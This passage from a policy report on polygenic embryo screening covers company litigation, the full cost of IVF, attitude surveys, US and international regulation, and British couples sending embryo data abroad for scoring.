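Genomic Prediction soon sued its partner Nucleus and Nathan Treff in federal court in New Jersey. Treff, who led the first published clinical case of polygenic screening, had left Genomic Prediction and become chief clinical officer of Nucleus. Genomic Prediction accused them both of taking trade secrets, including DNA sequencing methods and its software platform, and said that Treff had broken confidentiality and non-compete agreements. *Ex-Exec Accused Of Stealing IVF Co.'s Trade Secrets* (Baranauckas, 2025) describes what appears to be the same case. According to the complaint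 it describes, a co-founder quit abruptly and deleted everything on his company laptop, including the only copy of some materials.

Nucleus and Treff said, in an account published by their law firm, Manatt, that Treff left because of Genomic Prediction's unstable finances and a toxic workplace, and that the supposed secrets were standard practice, public knowledge or things the company had freely shared with its partner. Judge Susan Wigenton denied an injunction because Genomic Prediction had not shown that it was likely to win or that it would suffer harm a trial could not remedy. Her decision did not settle whether anyone took trade secrets.

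### The full bill for one family

The table shows prices for a hypothetical couple who need two IVF cycles to obtain five embryos with normal chromosomes. The price ranges for the medical steps come from UCSF, a university clinic in San Francisco. The storage fee comes from University of Rochester Medical Center's *Embryo Storage*, and the scoring fee is Nucleus's.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
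| Two IVF cycles | $28,000 | $40,000 |
| Hormone drugs for both | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Anaesthesia for both | $1,632 | $1,632 |
| Embryo testing for both | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| One year of storage | $600 | $600 |
| Polygenic scores | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| One frozen embryo transfer | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $52,232 | $70,232 |

The median American household had a pre-tax income of $83,730 in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. The couple's bill would be 62% to 84% of that income, and 93% to 125% of the median Black household's income of $56,020.

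Some couples would pay less, since Sher Fertility Solutions' *Investing in Your Future Family, with Complete Clarity* lists a package of two cycles for storing embryos at $25,295, about $2,700 below UCSF's lowest price for two cycles. Others would pay more, because UCSF's $2,000 for embryo testing is fairly low. In 2024, Extend Fertility charged $300 per embryo for the biopsy and about $225 for the laboratory work, or about $5,250 for ten embryos. FertilityIQ's *Costs of PGT-A* gives a typical American price of about $5,000 per cycle for chromosome testing.

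Each further transfer would add $4,000 to $6,000. Storing embryos for a later child also costs more each year. Rochester's storage fee rises from $600 in the first year to $2,500 in the fourth, although the clinic sends most embryos to an outside storage company after a year.

Orchid's price per embryo can understate the cost of each usable embryo. Its test includes the chromosome test, so the couple would also pay for embryos that turn out to be unusable. If five of ten embryos had abnormal chromosomes, Orchid would charge $25,000 to find and score the five normal ones.

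A couple already having IVF and testing their embryos' chromosomes would pay only the extra $6,000, about 7% of the median household income. Scores are therefore a fairly small extra expense for IVF patients but a very large one for couples who could conceive without treatment.

### Who uses IVF, and who pays for it

IVF accounted for about 100,000 births in the United States in 2024, or about 2.8% of all births. The other 97% of children were conceived without IVF, so their parents had no embryos to choose from.

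IVF patients differ from the general population in income, education and race. In the US government's National Survey of Family Growth, women with higher incomes and more education were more likely to have had medical help to become pregnant, as were white women compared with Black or Hispanic women. Insurance reduces the cost but does not remove these differences. In Massachusetts, where insurers have had to cover IVF since 1987, Tarun Jain and Mark Hornstein found in 2005 that fertility patients were still mostly white, highly educated and wealthy.

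About fifteen American states require some insurers to cover IVF. Dwoskin and colleagues note that California, the most populous state, requires this of all large insurers. But state laws do not bind employers who pay their workers' medical bills themselves, as many large companies do. Some of these employers still offer generous fertility benefits, which gives their staff an advantage over people who work for small firms or have no job.

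Insurance usually helps pay for IVF only when there is a medical reason, so a fertile couple who wanted to choose among embryos would normally pay for all of it. According to FertilityIQ, even insurance that covers IVF almost always excludes chromosome testing. Insurers are even less likely to pay for polygenic scores, because they are newer and more disputed.

Other countries pay for much of IVF with public money. Israel offers it free up to a second child. In England, national guidelines have long recommended three funded cycles for women under 40 who need IVF, but many areas pay for only one. Private treatment there can also be much cheaper than in America. The *April 2025 CIVF Price List V3* (2025) from Cambridge IVF, a clinic run by a National Health Service trust, lists three cycles with frozen embryos for £10,763, or roughly $14,000, which is the lowest price UCSF lists for one cycle.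 Injecting a sperm into each egg costs another £1,260.

Public funding would equalise access most in a country that paid for IVF and allowed polygenic screening. If patients there still had to buy the scores themselves, richer patients would have an advantage, but patients would need to pay thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands.

### What is known about the customers

No company appears to have published the incomes, education or ancestry of the people who buy its scores, so most information about them comes from individual stories. Dwoskin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Orchid's customers came mostly from Siddiqui's wealthy social circle. Two unnamed people told them that Shivon Zilis, a technology executive who has four children with Elon Musk, had been a client, and that at least one of those children was an Orchid baby. Zilis and Musk did not respond to requests for comment.

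Journalists are more likely to write about a billionaire's child than an accountant's, so these stories may exaggerate how rich the typical customer is. The customers NPR interviewed seem more ordinary. Christian Ward is a tax accountant in Las Vegas, and his wife Julia is a nurse practitioner. He has type 1 diabetes and signed up with Nucleus mainly to avoid passing it on. Max Reilly, a Herasight customer in Canada, was most worried about Alzheimer's disease but also wanted the smartest children possible. Companies may have put NPR in touch with customers who would make a good impression, so these interviews don't show what a typical customer is like either.

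Nucleus's choice of clinics also suggests who can get embryo scores. Its first partner was Beverly Hills Fertility, in one of the richest cities in America. Femtech Insider quotes the clinic's co-founder, Ellen Goldstein, as most excited about helping patients "beyond those struggling with infertility". Couples without infertility would pay the full bill. The partnership with Indira could bring scores to a much broader group, but Nucleus has announced only a plan to include its screening in routine care and has not said how many Indian patients have used it.

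The customers, however wealthy, are still too few to have changed the average of any large social group. If the richest 1% of American families have 1% of the country's births, they have about 36,000 children a year. Suppose that 500 of the children born to them in one year had been selected as embryos, and that selection had raised each child's IQ by 3 points. Those 500 would be about 1.4% of the group, and the group's average IQ would rise by about 0.04 points.

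### Will the scores become cheap?

Astral Codex Ten argues that new technologies soon reach poorer people. Its example is the mobile phone, which cost $12,000 in today's money in 1982, while a far better one now costs $50. The price of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2000 to around $100. The post expects embryo scores to get cheaper too, because sequencing prices are falling and most of the cost of analysis comes from developing a score, which only has to be done once. An old score should eventually cost almost nothing, like a drug whose patent has expired.

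Embryo test prices have not yet followed that pattern. Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo in April 2024, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, and the same in September 2026. If an ordinary genome costs $100 to sequence, sequencing can account for only a small part of that price, even allowing for the extra work of copying DNA from a few cells. Cheaper sequencing will therefore do little to lower what Orchid's customers pay unless competition forces the company to cut its other costs or its profit.

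There is some sign of competition. Nucleus charges a flat fee of $6,000, which works out at $1,200 per embryo for a couple with five and $300 for a couple with twenty. It can do this because scoring another embryo takes little computing once a laboratory has produced the data. But a flat fee most benefits couples with many embryos, who tend to be younger or able to afford several cycles.

Free scores could push prices down further. In principle, a couple can calculate the scores themselves if they have the DNA file from each embryo's test and a published list of variants with their weights.

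Calculating the embryos' scores takes some skill. The couple may first have to fill in gaps in the embryos' data using their own sequenced DNA. They also have to check that the embryo file and the score count the same allele at each variant. If the alleles don't match, a variant that raises the risk of disease will count as one that lowers it.

In mid-2025 Astral Codex Ten judged the free scores much worse than the companies' own. That changed for some diseases in October, when Nucleus Genomics published the weights of its nine Origin scores. For intelligence, anyone with the right expertise could rebuild the score that Herasight made from public data, though it is less accurate than the company's commercial one. So it is quite plausible that good scores will cost IVF patients little or nothing within a few years.

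### Why IVF is likely to remain the main cost

If the scores were free, the example couple would save only $6,000, or 9% to 11% of their bill. They would still pay at least $46,000 for two cycles of IVF and a transfer.

IVF has not become cheaper the way sequencing has, as Astral Codex Ten concedes. The post puts the American price at $15,000 per cycle, while Dwoskin and colleagues give an average of $20,000. The University of Rochester Medical Center listed a first cycle at $7,500 in January 2025 and was charging $9,790 by July 2026, or 31% more. One clinic cannot establish a national trend, and its package may have changed, but the increase shows that prices don't always fall as a technology matures. Much of the cost of IVF is the time of doctors, nurses and embryologists, who monitor each patient, collect the eggs and look after the embryos.

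The low prices in Cambridge suggest that IVF could cost Americans much less than it does. Embryo testing could too, since FertilityIQ gives a price of 20,000 rupees (less than $250) in India for the chromosome testing that costs about $5,000 in the United States. American prices therefore depend on how the country organises and pays for health care as well as on the technology. But even free IVF would be physically demanding, and many fertile couples would not want to go through it for a modest change in their child's risks.

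Astral Codex Ten argues that governments should pay for embryo selection because it would save them money on later health care. A government with a limited budget would get far more for its money by paying for the scores of people already having IVF than by paying for fertile couples to have IVF. If Genomic Prediction's claim about diabetes is right, preventing one case would take ten couples, whose scores would cost $32,500. If those couples could have conceived naturally and had IVF only for the scores, the cost would be about $495,000, even at the lower prices in the table. Selection would also reduce the risk of other diseases, so preventing diabetes would not have to justify the whole cost in either case.

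Such a policy would remove the price of the score as a barrier for IVF patients, but it would not help people who cannot afford IVF. In the United States, it would give a free benefit to a group that is richer than average.

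## Surveys and interviews: who would use embryo scores, and for what

Price limits who can buy embryo scores, but the effect on society also depends on who wants them and what those people would select for. Companies publish almost nothing about their customers, so researchers have asked the public, fertility doctors and IVF patients. Most members of the public who answered have probably never had embryos to choose from.

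### Approval for diseases and for other traits

Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, surveyed 1,435 American adults, using quotas for age, gender and race. Participants saw an animated introduction and sample reports on two embryos, and the researchers kept only those who answered at least five of seven comprehension questions correctly. Of these, 72% approved of people using polygenic screening and 11% disapproved, though approval depended heavily on the purpose.

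| What the score predicts | Approve of choosing an embryo by it | Approve of using it to prepare for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Physical illness | 77% | 84% |
| Psychiatric illness | 72% | 81% |
| Behavioural traits | 36% | 47% |
| Physical traits | 30% | 42% |

When the researchers asked about individual conditions and traits, 81% approved of screening for cancer, 37% for intelligence and 19% for skin colour. About 40% disapproved of screening for intelligence, and the rest were unsure.

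About half of the same respondents were very or extremely concerned that the high cost would increase inequality, and similar numbers worried about eugenics and about scores that don't serve all ethnic groups equally. Since 72% approved of the technology, more than a fifth of the sample must have approved despite being this concerned about inequality, so the concern doesn't reliably turn people against it. Barlevy, Furrer and colleagues (2025), in *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening*, found that concern about eugenics was more closely linked to disapproval of screening for traits than to disapproval of screening for diseases.

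### A slightly better chance of a top college

People can approve of a choice for others without wanting to make it themselves. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 Americans how likely they would be to use a service that improved their child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges. They randomly assigned each person to be asked about embryo screening, gene editing or a course for the SAT, the American college admissions test. They explained that about 3% of final-year high school students go to such a college and that the service would raise the chance to 5%. Participants had to assume that the service was free. Those asked about screening or editing also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF.

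| Service | Average stated likelihood of use | Share more than 50% likely to use it | No moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo screening | 43% | 38% | 58% |
| Gene editing | 34% | 28% | 41% |
| SAT course | 69% | 68% | 76% |

An increase from 3% to 5% means that 50 couples would have to select embryos for one more child to attend a top college. Current scores might achieve roughly this increase under good conditions. In the liability threshold model, it requires a shift of 0.24 standard deviations. A couple with ten embryos could expect about that much from an education score that explains 5% of the variation, the share Merchant gives for siblings, if all ten could lead to a birth. The interest that Meyer and colleagues found therefore didn't depend on a wildly exaggerated promise, although nobody knows whether participants thought of the change as two percentage points or as an increase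 of two-thirds.

The researchers also told half the participants that one in ten people having babies used the service, and the other half that nine in ten did. The second group's average likelihood of using embryo screening was five points higher, a small effect for such a large difference in other people's behaviour.

### Asking for information and acting on it

A 2026 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, examined separately whether people want embryo scores and whether they use them. The sample was 1,467 American adults, according to *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, a press release from the lead author's institute, the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The researchers asked 735 of them whether they would test embryos for four attributes. They gave the other 732 genetic information about pairs of embryos and had them choose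 one from each pair. The last column of the table shows how much less often people picked an embryo with an above-average chance of the attribute than one with an average chance.

| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in the chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

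A 40-point fall would occur if, for example, 30% of people picked the higher-risk embryo and 70% picked the other. According to the press release, the distinction between medical and non-medical traits largely disappears once people have the information. Awad attributes the difference to deliberate ignorance, meaning that people avoid information they would act on if they had it.

The figures support this better for antisocial behaviour than for IQ. Willingness to test for low IQ was 82% of that for heart disease, and low IQ had 80% as much effect on the choice, so the ratio hardly changed. For antisocial behaviour, the ratio rose from 73% for willingness to test to 90% for effect on the choice, while for vision impairment, a medical condition, it fell from 70% to 48%. The two measures use different scales, so these comparisons are only a rough guide, but they suggest that people care more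 about how a condition might affect a child's life than about whether it counts as medical.

The people making these choices also could not decline the information. In a clinic, a couple who don't want an IQ score need not order one. But some companies sell intelligence and disease scores together, and a couple who bought both because of diabetes in the family might then use the intelligence score as well. More couples could therefore select for intelligence than would request a score for it.

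About 61% of respondents were willing to test for the non-medical traits, more than in earlier studies. The researchers think much of the increase may come from their wording, since they asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ. They also presented all four risks in the same format, as if science could predict behaviour as accurately as heart disease.

### Singapore, Malaysia and China

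Awad's team repeated the experiment with 623 adults in China and found the same pattern, with slightly larger differences between embryos. *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* (Haining, Toh and colleagues, 2025) adapted Meyer's survey for Singapore, where the law doesn't allow polygenic embryo screening. The 458 people asked about embryo screening rated their likelihood of using it at 57% on average, compared with 43% in the United States. The true difference may be slightly larger, because everyone in the Singaporean survey was told that only 10% of people used the service.

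Haining and colleagues attribute the greater interest to the value Singaporeans place on education. But Singaporeans were slightly more likely than Americans to call embryo selection morally wrong (20% versus 17%), because fewer were undecided. All the participants had already joined a health research panel, so they may be more open to medical technology than other Singaporeans.

Muhsin, Akbar and colleagues (2026), in *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, got a very different result among 575 Muslim undergraduates at an Islamic university. About 55% rejected choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence or appearance, and 21% accepted it. Some reasoned that God had created people for a purpose and that humans should not interfere.

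Religion alone can't explain the contrast with Singapore. Malays there, most of whom are Muslim, gave an average likelihood of 70%, higher than Chinese (57%) or Indian (40%) Singaporeans, although the averages for Malays and Indians are imprecise because the panel had few of them. The questions also differed, because the Malaysian students judged whether selection was acceptable, while the Singaporeans said how likely they were to use it to help their own child. The students had also taken courses in Islamic ethics and heard about the religious and legal issues before answering.

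In the Malaysian survey, 85% agreed that human enhancement technologies would increase social inequality. The question was leading, because it included the words "because only the rich can afford these".

### Doctors, and patients who have been through IVF

Fertility doctors are far more sceptical than the public. *Survey of U.S. reproductive medicine clinicians’ attitudes on polygenic embryo screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2025) found that only 12% of 152 American specialists approved of polygenic screening, while 46% disapproved and 42% were uncertain. More than half approved of its use for diseases, but only 6% to 7% approved of its use for behavioural or physical traits. Even so, 44% would vote to allow it and 45% to forbid it, so some doctors evidently think patients should be free to buy a test that they themselves would not recommend.

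*Divergence Between Clinician and Patient Perspectives on Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Barlevy, Cenolli and colleagues, 2023) explored this difference through long interviews with 27 American fertility doctors and 26 people who were having IVF or had recently had it. Most of the doctors would not discuss or offer the scores, or would do so only in certain circumstances, such as when a patient raised the subject. All 26 patients thought the scores could be useful to themselves or others, and only two said they had no interest. The groups differed most over screening for intelligence, which most doctors who mentioned it opposed and most patients who mentioned it favoured. The patients were well educated and wealthy, and only 11% of the invited doctors agreed to take part.

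Genetic counsellors could help patients understand what the scores mean. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) reviewed 54 articles and found repeated concern that there may be too few counsellors, and that doctors may lack the time and knowledge to explain the scores themselves.

Patients with experience of genetic embryo testing were among the least interested in polygenic scores. For *Perspectives of preimplantation genetic testing patients in Belgium*, Siermann, Vermeesch and colleagues interviewed 28 people who had been through IVF to avoid a single-gene disease or because of a chromosome rearrangement. Most would not have wanted polygenic scores as an extra. They remembered the treatment as physically and emotionally exhausting, with few embryos left at the end, and did not want another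 reason to reject one. They saw much less use in lowering the probability of a disease than in ruling out the one in their family. Several said they might have accepted the scores at the start of treatment but would probably have regretted it later.

It is hard to say how much of the difference between the Belgian and American patients comes from experience. Belgium's ban on non-medical selection may have influenced opinion there, and the Belgian interviewees were people who answered a letter from the researchers. None of them had used polygenic scores, and the American interviewers did not recruit people who had.

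### Which groups are most interested

If richer and better-educated people were also keener to select embryos, demand would add to the inequality that prices create. Meyer and colleagues found some evidence of this. Americans with at least a bachelor's degree gave an average likelihood of using embryo scores of 48%, compared with 40% for those without one. In Singapore, education made no significant difference, but income did. People with a household income of at least 10,000 Singapore dollars a month averaged 65%, compared with 54% for those with less, even though the service in the question was free.

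These differences are small next to differences in access. Suppose Americans acted on their answers, every IVF patient could get the scores for free, and selection added three IQ points. Among children born through IVF, graduates' children would gain an average of 0.24 points more than non-graduates' children. If graduates and non-graduates used IVF equally, so that it accounted for 2.8% of births in each group, the difference across all children would be less than 0.01 points. Differences in demand would matter far more if IVF became common.

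In Meyer's survey, younger Americans were somewhat more interested, with an average of 48% among people under 35, but Haining and colleagues found no association with age in Singapore. They also found that religious people were less willing than others to use gene editing, but they report no such difference for embryo selection.

Evidence on political differences is more limited. Liberals made up 57% of the American sample in the 2024 survey by Furrer and colleagues. Approval was similar when the researchers weighted the answers to match the country's political make-up, so there is probably no very large divide between left and right.

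### From interest to an IVF cycle

In the 2024 survey, 82% of respondents said they would be at least slightly interested in polygenic screening if they were already having IVF, but only 30% would probably or definitely consider having IVF in order to use it. The 30% figure is implausibly high as a forecast of how many people would do so. If 30% of American births came from IVF, there would be more than a million IVF births a year, ten times as many as in 2024.

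Among people who were at least slightly interested, the median amount they would pay was $1,000 if someone else covered the IVF. That is less than a third of Genomic Prediction's price for five embryos. The mean was $3,240, because a few people would pay far more, up to $100,000. At current prices, these few people are the most likely customers.

Opinions also change easily. In a separate experiment with 192 people, Furrer and colleagues listed possible concerns at either the start or the end of the survey. Approval was 71% when the concerns came last and 43% when they came first. Disapproval was only about four points higher when the concerns came first, and most of the remaining difference was in the share of people who were unsure. Capalbo and colleagues caution that high approval in such surveys may be a first reaction to the general idea. Marketing could raise approval, especially if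 companies advertise relative instead of absolute risk reductions.

The burden of IVF matters even to people at high risk of cancer. *Reproductive Decision‐Making Among BRCA1/2 Pathogenic Variants Carriers and Physicians* reports that 65 of 89 carriers of *BRCA* variants, which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, would have used single-gene embryo testing or would consider it. Of the 24 who would not, 17 were concerned about the hormone injections. But in *Attitudes toward genetic testing, family planning and preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of families with a variant in *CDKN2A* that causes melanoma, 19% of confirmed carriers would consider embryo testing and 47% would not. Polygenic scores usually offer a much smaller reduction in risk, so fertile couples have less reason to go through IVF for them.

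By 2020, existing embryo tests were used in 40% of American IVF cycles, which gives a rough check on the 82% figure. Not all the untested cycles were refusals, since some patients had too few embryos to test and others may never have been offered a test. If polygenic scoring were used in the same share of cycles, and those cycles led to births as often as the rest, about 1.1% of American children would be born from scored embryos.

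Attitudes may still change as the technology becomes familiar. Meyer and colleagues point out that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, over 60% supported it and would consider using it. Nearly half a century later, IVF accounts for fewer than 3% of American births. This shows that a treatment can win wide approval and remain uncommon, but not that people failed to follow through on their intentions, since most couples never need IVF.

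## Laws, professional statements and advertising rulings

Couples can use embryo scores only where the law and a clinic allow it. American clinics may rank embryos by predicted intelligence, but it is illegal for British clinics to do so. Legal documents are good evidence of what doctors and companies may do but weaker evidence of what patients do, because a couple can send an embryo's genetic data abroad in a few minutes.

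### Why no American agency approves the scores

Two federal agencies oversee medical tests in the United States, and neither checks whether an embryo score predicts anything before a company sells it.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services certifies laboratories under a 1988 law known as CLIA. Its inspectors check staff qualifications, quality control and whether the laboratory measures samples correctly (analytical validity). They don't check whether the result predicts a disease (clinical validity) or helps the people who receive it (clinical utility). A certificate gives some reassurance that a laboratory reads embryos' DNA properly, but reading errors reduce the expected gain by only about 5% to 10%. A certified laboratory could still sell a score that predicts no better than chance.

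The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including the test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories. Embryo tests are generally laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs, and the FDA has mostly not regulated these. In May 2024 it adopted a rule that would have phased in device regulation of these tests over four years. Laboratory trade groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, holding that such a test is a professional service and not a device. The FDA did not appeal and formally withdrew the rule that September. Congress could still give the FDA this power, but it had repeatedly failed to pass bills to do so before the ruling.

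When Nucleus launched its embryo scores in June 2025, it could also argue that it did not test the embryos itself. According to TBPN Digest, the company avoids FDA device classification by not recommending which embryo to transfer and by not treating trait predictions as medical diagnosis.

This argument is stronger for some predictions than for others. The legal definition of a device depends largely on whether the seller intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Parents buy a diabetes score to avoid diabetes, whereas a prediction of left-handedness has little to do with disease. The FDA has also acted against a seller of genetic information before, ordering 23andMe in 2013 to stop selling health reports directly to consumers until the agency had authorised them. The Texas ruling protects laboratories' work, so it may not cover a company that only runs software on another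 laboratory's data. The FDA does not appear to have tested this question against any seller of embryo scores.

States can set stricter rules than the federal government. New York requires laboratories that test its residents' samples to hold a state permit, and state scientists review the evidence for many laboratory-developed tests before the tests go on sale. These requirements are probably why Nucleus could not offer its service in New York in November 2025, when it was running more than 1,000 advertisements in the city's subway (TBPN Digest, *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit*, 2025).

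### What fertility doctors and geneticists advise

No agency approves polygenic embryo screening, so the main medical judgements come from professional societies such as the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents fertility specialists. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an ethics committee opinion that first appeared in December 2025, advises clinics not to offer the screening as a service. The committee recommends that doctors use it only in research that an ethics board supervises. It declined to discuss selection for height, intelligence or eye colour, which it considers outside reproductive medicine.

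Several of the committee's reasons are scientific. It notes that the scores come mostly from adults of European ancestry who grew up in a different environment, and that many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for a ranking to make much difference. It also warns that relative risks can mislead patients. Its example is type 1 diabetes, where selection would cut the risk by 35% in relative terms but by only 0.12 percentage points, because the disease affects 0.34% of Americans. About 830 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. The committee accepts that the benefit depends on the couple's starting risk.

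It says that polygenic scores account for only 5% to 10% of clinical variation, a figure that is too low for some diseases. Herasight and Nucleus report 21% to 23% for type 2 diabetes.

The other reasons concern families. Parents who transfer the best-scoring embryo first may come to see their later children as less healthy. A child who believes that good genes offer protection may take more risks. Parents might also push a child towards activities that suit the child's scores, or hold the child back from other activities. These effects are plausible, but no study has followed selected children long enough to test for them.

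The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had reached the same conclusion two years earlier, stating in *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection* (Grebe, Khushf and colleagues, 2023) that the practice had "moved too fast with too little evidence". The statement uses coronary artery disease, one of the best-predicted conditions, to show how little one family can learn from a score. More than half of the people in the top tenth of genetic risk are never diagnosed with the disease, while 16% of those in the bottom tenth are.

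They also point out that adults can respond to a high score with earlier check-ups, a better diet or preventive drugs, whereas the only decision about an embryo is whether to transfer it. Parents who would not otherwise need IVF also take on its risks, which include pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and premature birth. They argue that any polygenic test should come with a test for single variants with large effects.

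Grebe and colleagues found only one study that compared scores from embryos with scores from the children they became. The company studies described earlier have since provided some of the missing evidence.

Neither society can stop a clinic from offering the scores, although a patient who sued a doctor might cite the societies' advice as evidence of good practice. Such advice seems to have a limited effect, judging by chromosome testing (PGT-A). Grebe and colleagues note that routine use of PGT-A in infertile women is unproven according to obstetricians' official guidance, yet genetic testing of embryos is common in American clinics.

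### The ruling on Nucleus's advertising

Most American regulation of embryo scores so far concerns what companies say about them. For example, one of Nucleus's subway slogans was "IQ is 50% genetic". Even if that is true of the differences between people, it doesn't show how much of those differences the company's score can predict. Nucleus puts that share at 19% for its newest score.

On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims about its IVF+ service. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. Radar Digital reports that NAD concluded Nucleus's evidence did not show that it could accurately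 identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. NAD also objected to advertisements implying that Nucleus could reliably predict hair colour and individual differences in the risk of certain diseases.

This finding fits the sibling studies. Even at Nucleus's stated accuracy, a score would often fail to identify the brightest embryo in one family, although selecting embryos by score could still raise the average of a large group. An advertisement promising a few extra points on average, with a wide margin of error, would make a different claim from the one NAD rejected.

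NAD cannot fine a company or stop it from selling a product. If an advertiser ignores a recommendation, NAD can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a false-advertising order that the FTC had issued through its own administrative process. The agency can still sue advertisers in federal court, which is usually slower.

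Nucleus disagreed with the decision and announced that it would appeal to a panel of the National Advertising Review Board, which belongs to the same organisation as NAD. For comparison, BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen NAD+* (2026) dates NAD's decision against Niagen, a dietary supplement manufacturer, to 16 March. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen* (2026), published about nine weeks later, reports that the appeal panel also ruled that Niagen should change or drop several claims. At that pace, Nucleus would have had an answer by mid-November, but no outcome appears to be public as of early December. Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions that month.

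### Consumer suits and proposed laws

Customers who feel misled about embryo tests can sue, but such cases are hard to win. Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims* describes a proposed class action that accused a chain of clinics of marketing embryo tests deceptively. A federal judge in Colorado dismissed it because none of the patients claimed that their own tests had been inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy.

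Buyers of polygenic scores would find this even harder to show. If a report gives an embryo an 8% risk of heart disease and the child develops it at 60, the report may still have been correct. Customers could instead argue, without waiting for a child to fall ill, that they paid for a more accurate product than they received. The law firm Migliaccio & Rathod is looking into claims against both companies, according to its *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation*. Such an investigation is partly a search for clients and does not mean that anyone has sued.

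Since 2015, Congress's annual spending laws have stopped the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Congress has set no similar limit on the traits for which parents may select embryos, and no state appears to have banned polygenic scoring of embryos. Some state laws on embryos could affect the practice indirectly. Louisiana, for example, forbids the intentional destruction of viable IVF embryos, so a couple there could choose which embryo to transfer first but could not discard viable ones with poor scores.

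Pressure for a federal law comes partly from religious and social conservatives. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) urge Congress to intervene. They argue that embryo screening stigmatises disability and weakens parents' unconditional love, and that federal oversight is fragmented. They also object that artificial intelligence puts opaque systems in charge of decisions that belong to human conscience. Most embryo scores are weighted sums, a simpler method than this objection suggests, but outsiders usually can't check them because companies keep the weights secret. A disclosure rule could change that without restricting anyone's choice of embryo.

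### Embryo testing law in other countries

Many countries allow embryo testing only for particular purposes. The table simplifies the main rules and includes the United States for comparison.

| Country | Testing allowed | Who decides | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Serious inherited conditions for which the embryo is at particular risk; faults that could prevent a live birth; a few other purposes | The national fertility regulator, condition by condition | Action against the clinic, up to loss of its licence |
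| Germany | High risk of a serious hereditary disease; serious damage likely to cause miscarriage or stillbirth | An ethics commission, case by case | Up to a year in prison, or a fine |
| France | A particularly serious, incurable genetic disease already identified in the family | Doctors at an authorised prenatal diagnosis centre | Up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine |
| Israel | Medical purposes; sex selection for other reasons only in exceptional cases | Doctors under health ministry rules; a committee for sex selection | Mainly action against the clinic or laboratory |
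| China | Single-gene, chromosomal and sex-linked diseases; couples at high risk of having an affected child | Licensed hospitals under national rules | A warning, a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) and discipline for staff |
| Australia | Conditions that would severely limit quality of life; raising the chance of a birth; tissue matching | Accredited clinics under national guidelines and state law | Loss of accreditation; prosecution under some laws |
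| United States | No national limit | Parents and clinics | None specific to embryo scores |

In September 2025, the board of Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), confirmed that polygenic screening is unlawful. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, explains the law in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. A clinic may test for an inherited condition only if the family is known to carry it and there is a significant risk that a child with the abnormality would become seriously ill. Two carriers of cystic fibrosis meet this requirement, but a polygenic score does not qualify a couple with several diabetic relatives, because it does not identify a particular inherited fault.

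French law excludes the scores even more clearly, because doctors may look only for the disease already identified in the family. Germany also restricts how many eggs doctors may fertilise in one cycle, so couples there would often have few embryos to rank even if scoring were legal.

The rules in Israel and China are less explicit. China's rules mention couples at high risk of having an affected child, which might allow polygenic scores for a disease in families with a strong history of it, though not scores for height or intelligence. Israel already pays for IVF up to a second child, so if its health ministry approved the scores, it would be one of the few places where most patients could use them at little extra cost.

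Few of the diseases that companies score would severely limit a person's quality of life from an early age. Australian companies don't offer the tests, according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*

### British embryos scored in America

In *IVF couples in Britain use legal loophole to get IQ predictions*, Devlin (2025) reported in the Guardian in December that some British couples had got around the ban by using data protection law to demand their embryos' raw genetic data, which they then sent abroad for scoring. The couples were patients of the Avenues clinic in London, according to the European Institute of Bioethics, and the American company Herasight calculated their scores. The couples then told the clinic which embryo they wanted. Nobody seems to know how many couples have done this.

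The method works because Britain allows clinics to test embryos for chromosome errors. Herasight can calculate polygenic scores from the data of that routine test if it also has the parents' DNA. The only unusual thing the clinic has to do is hand over the data file.

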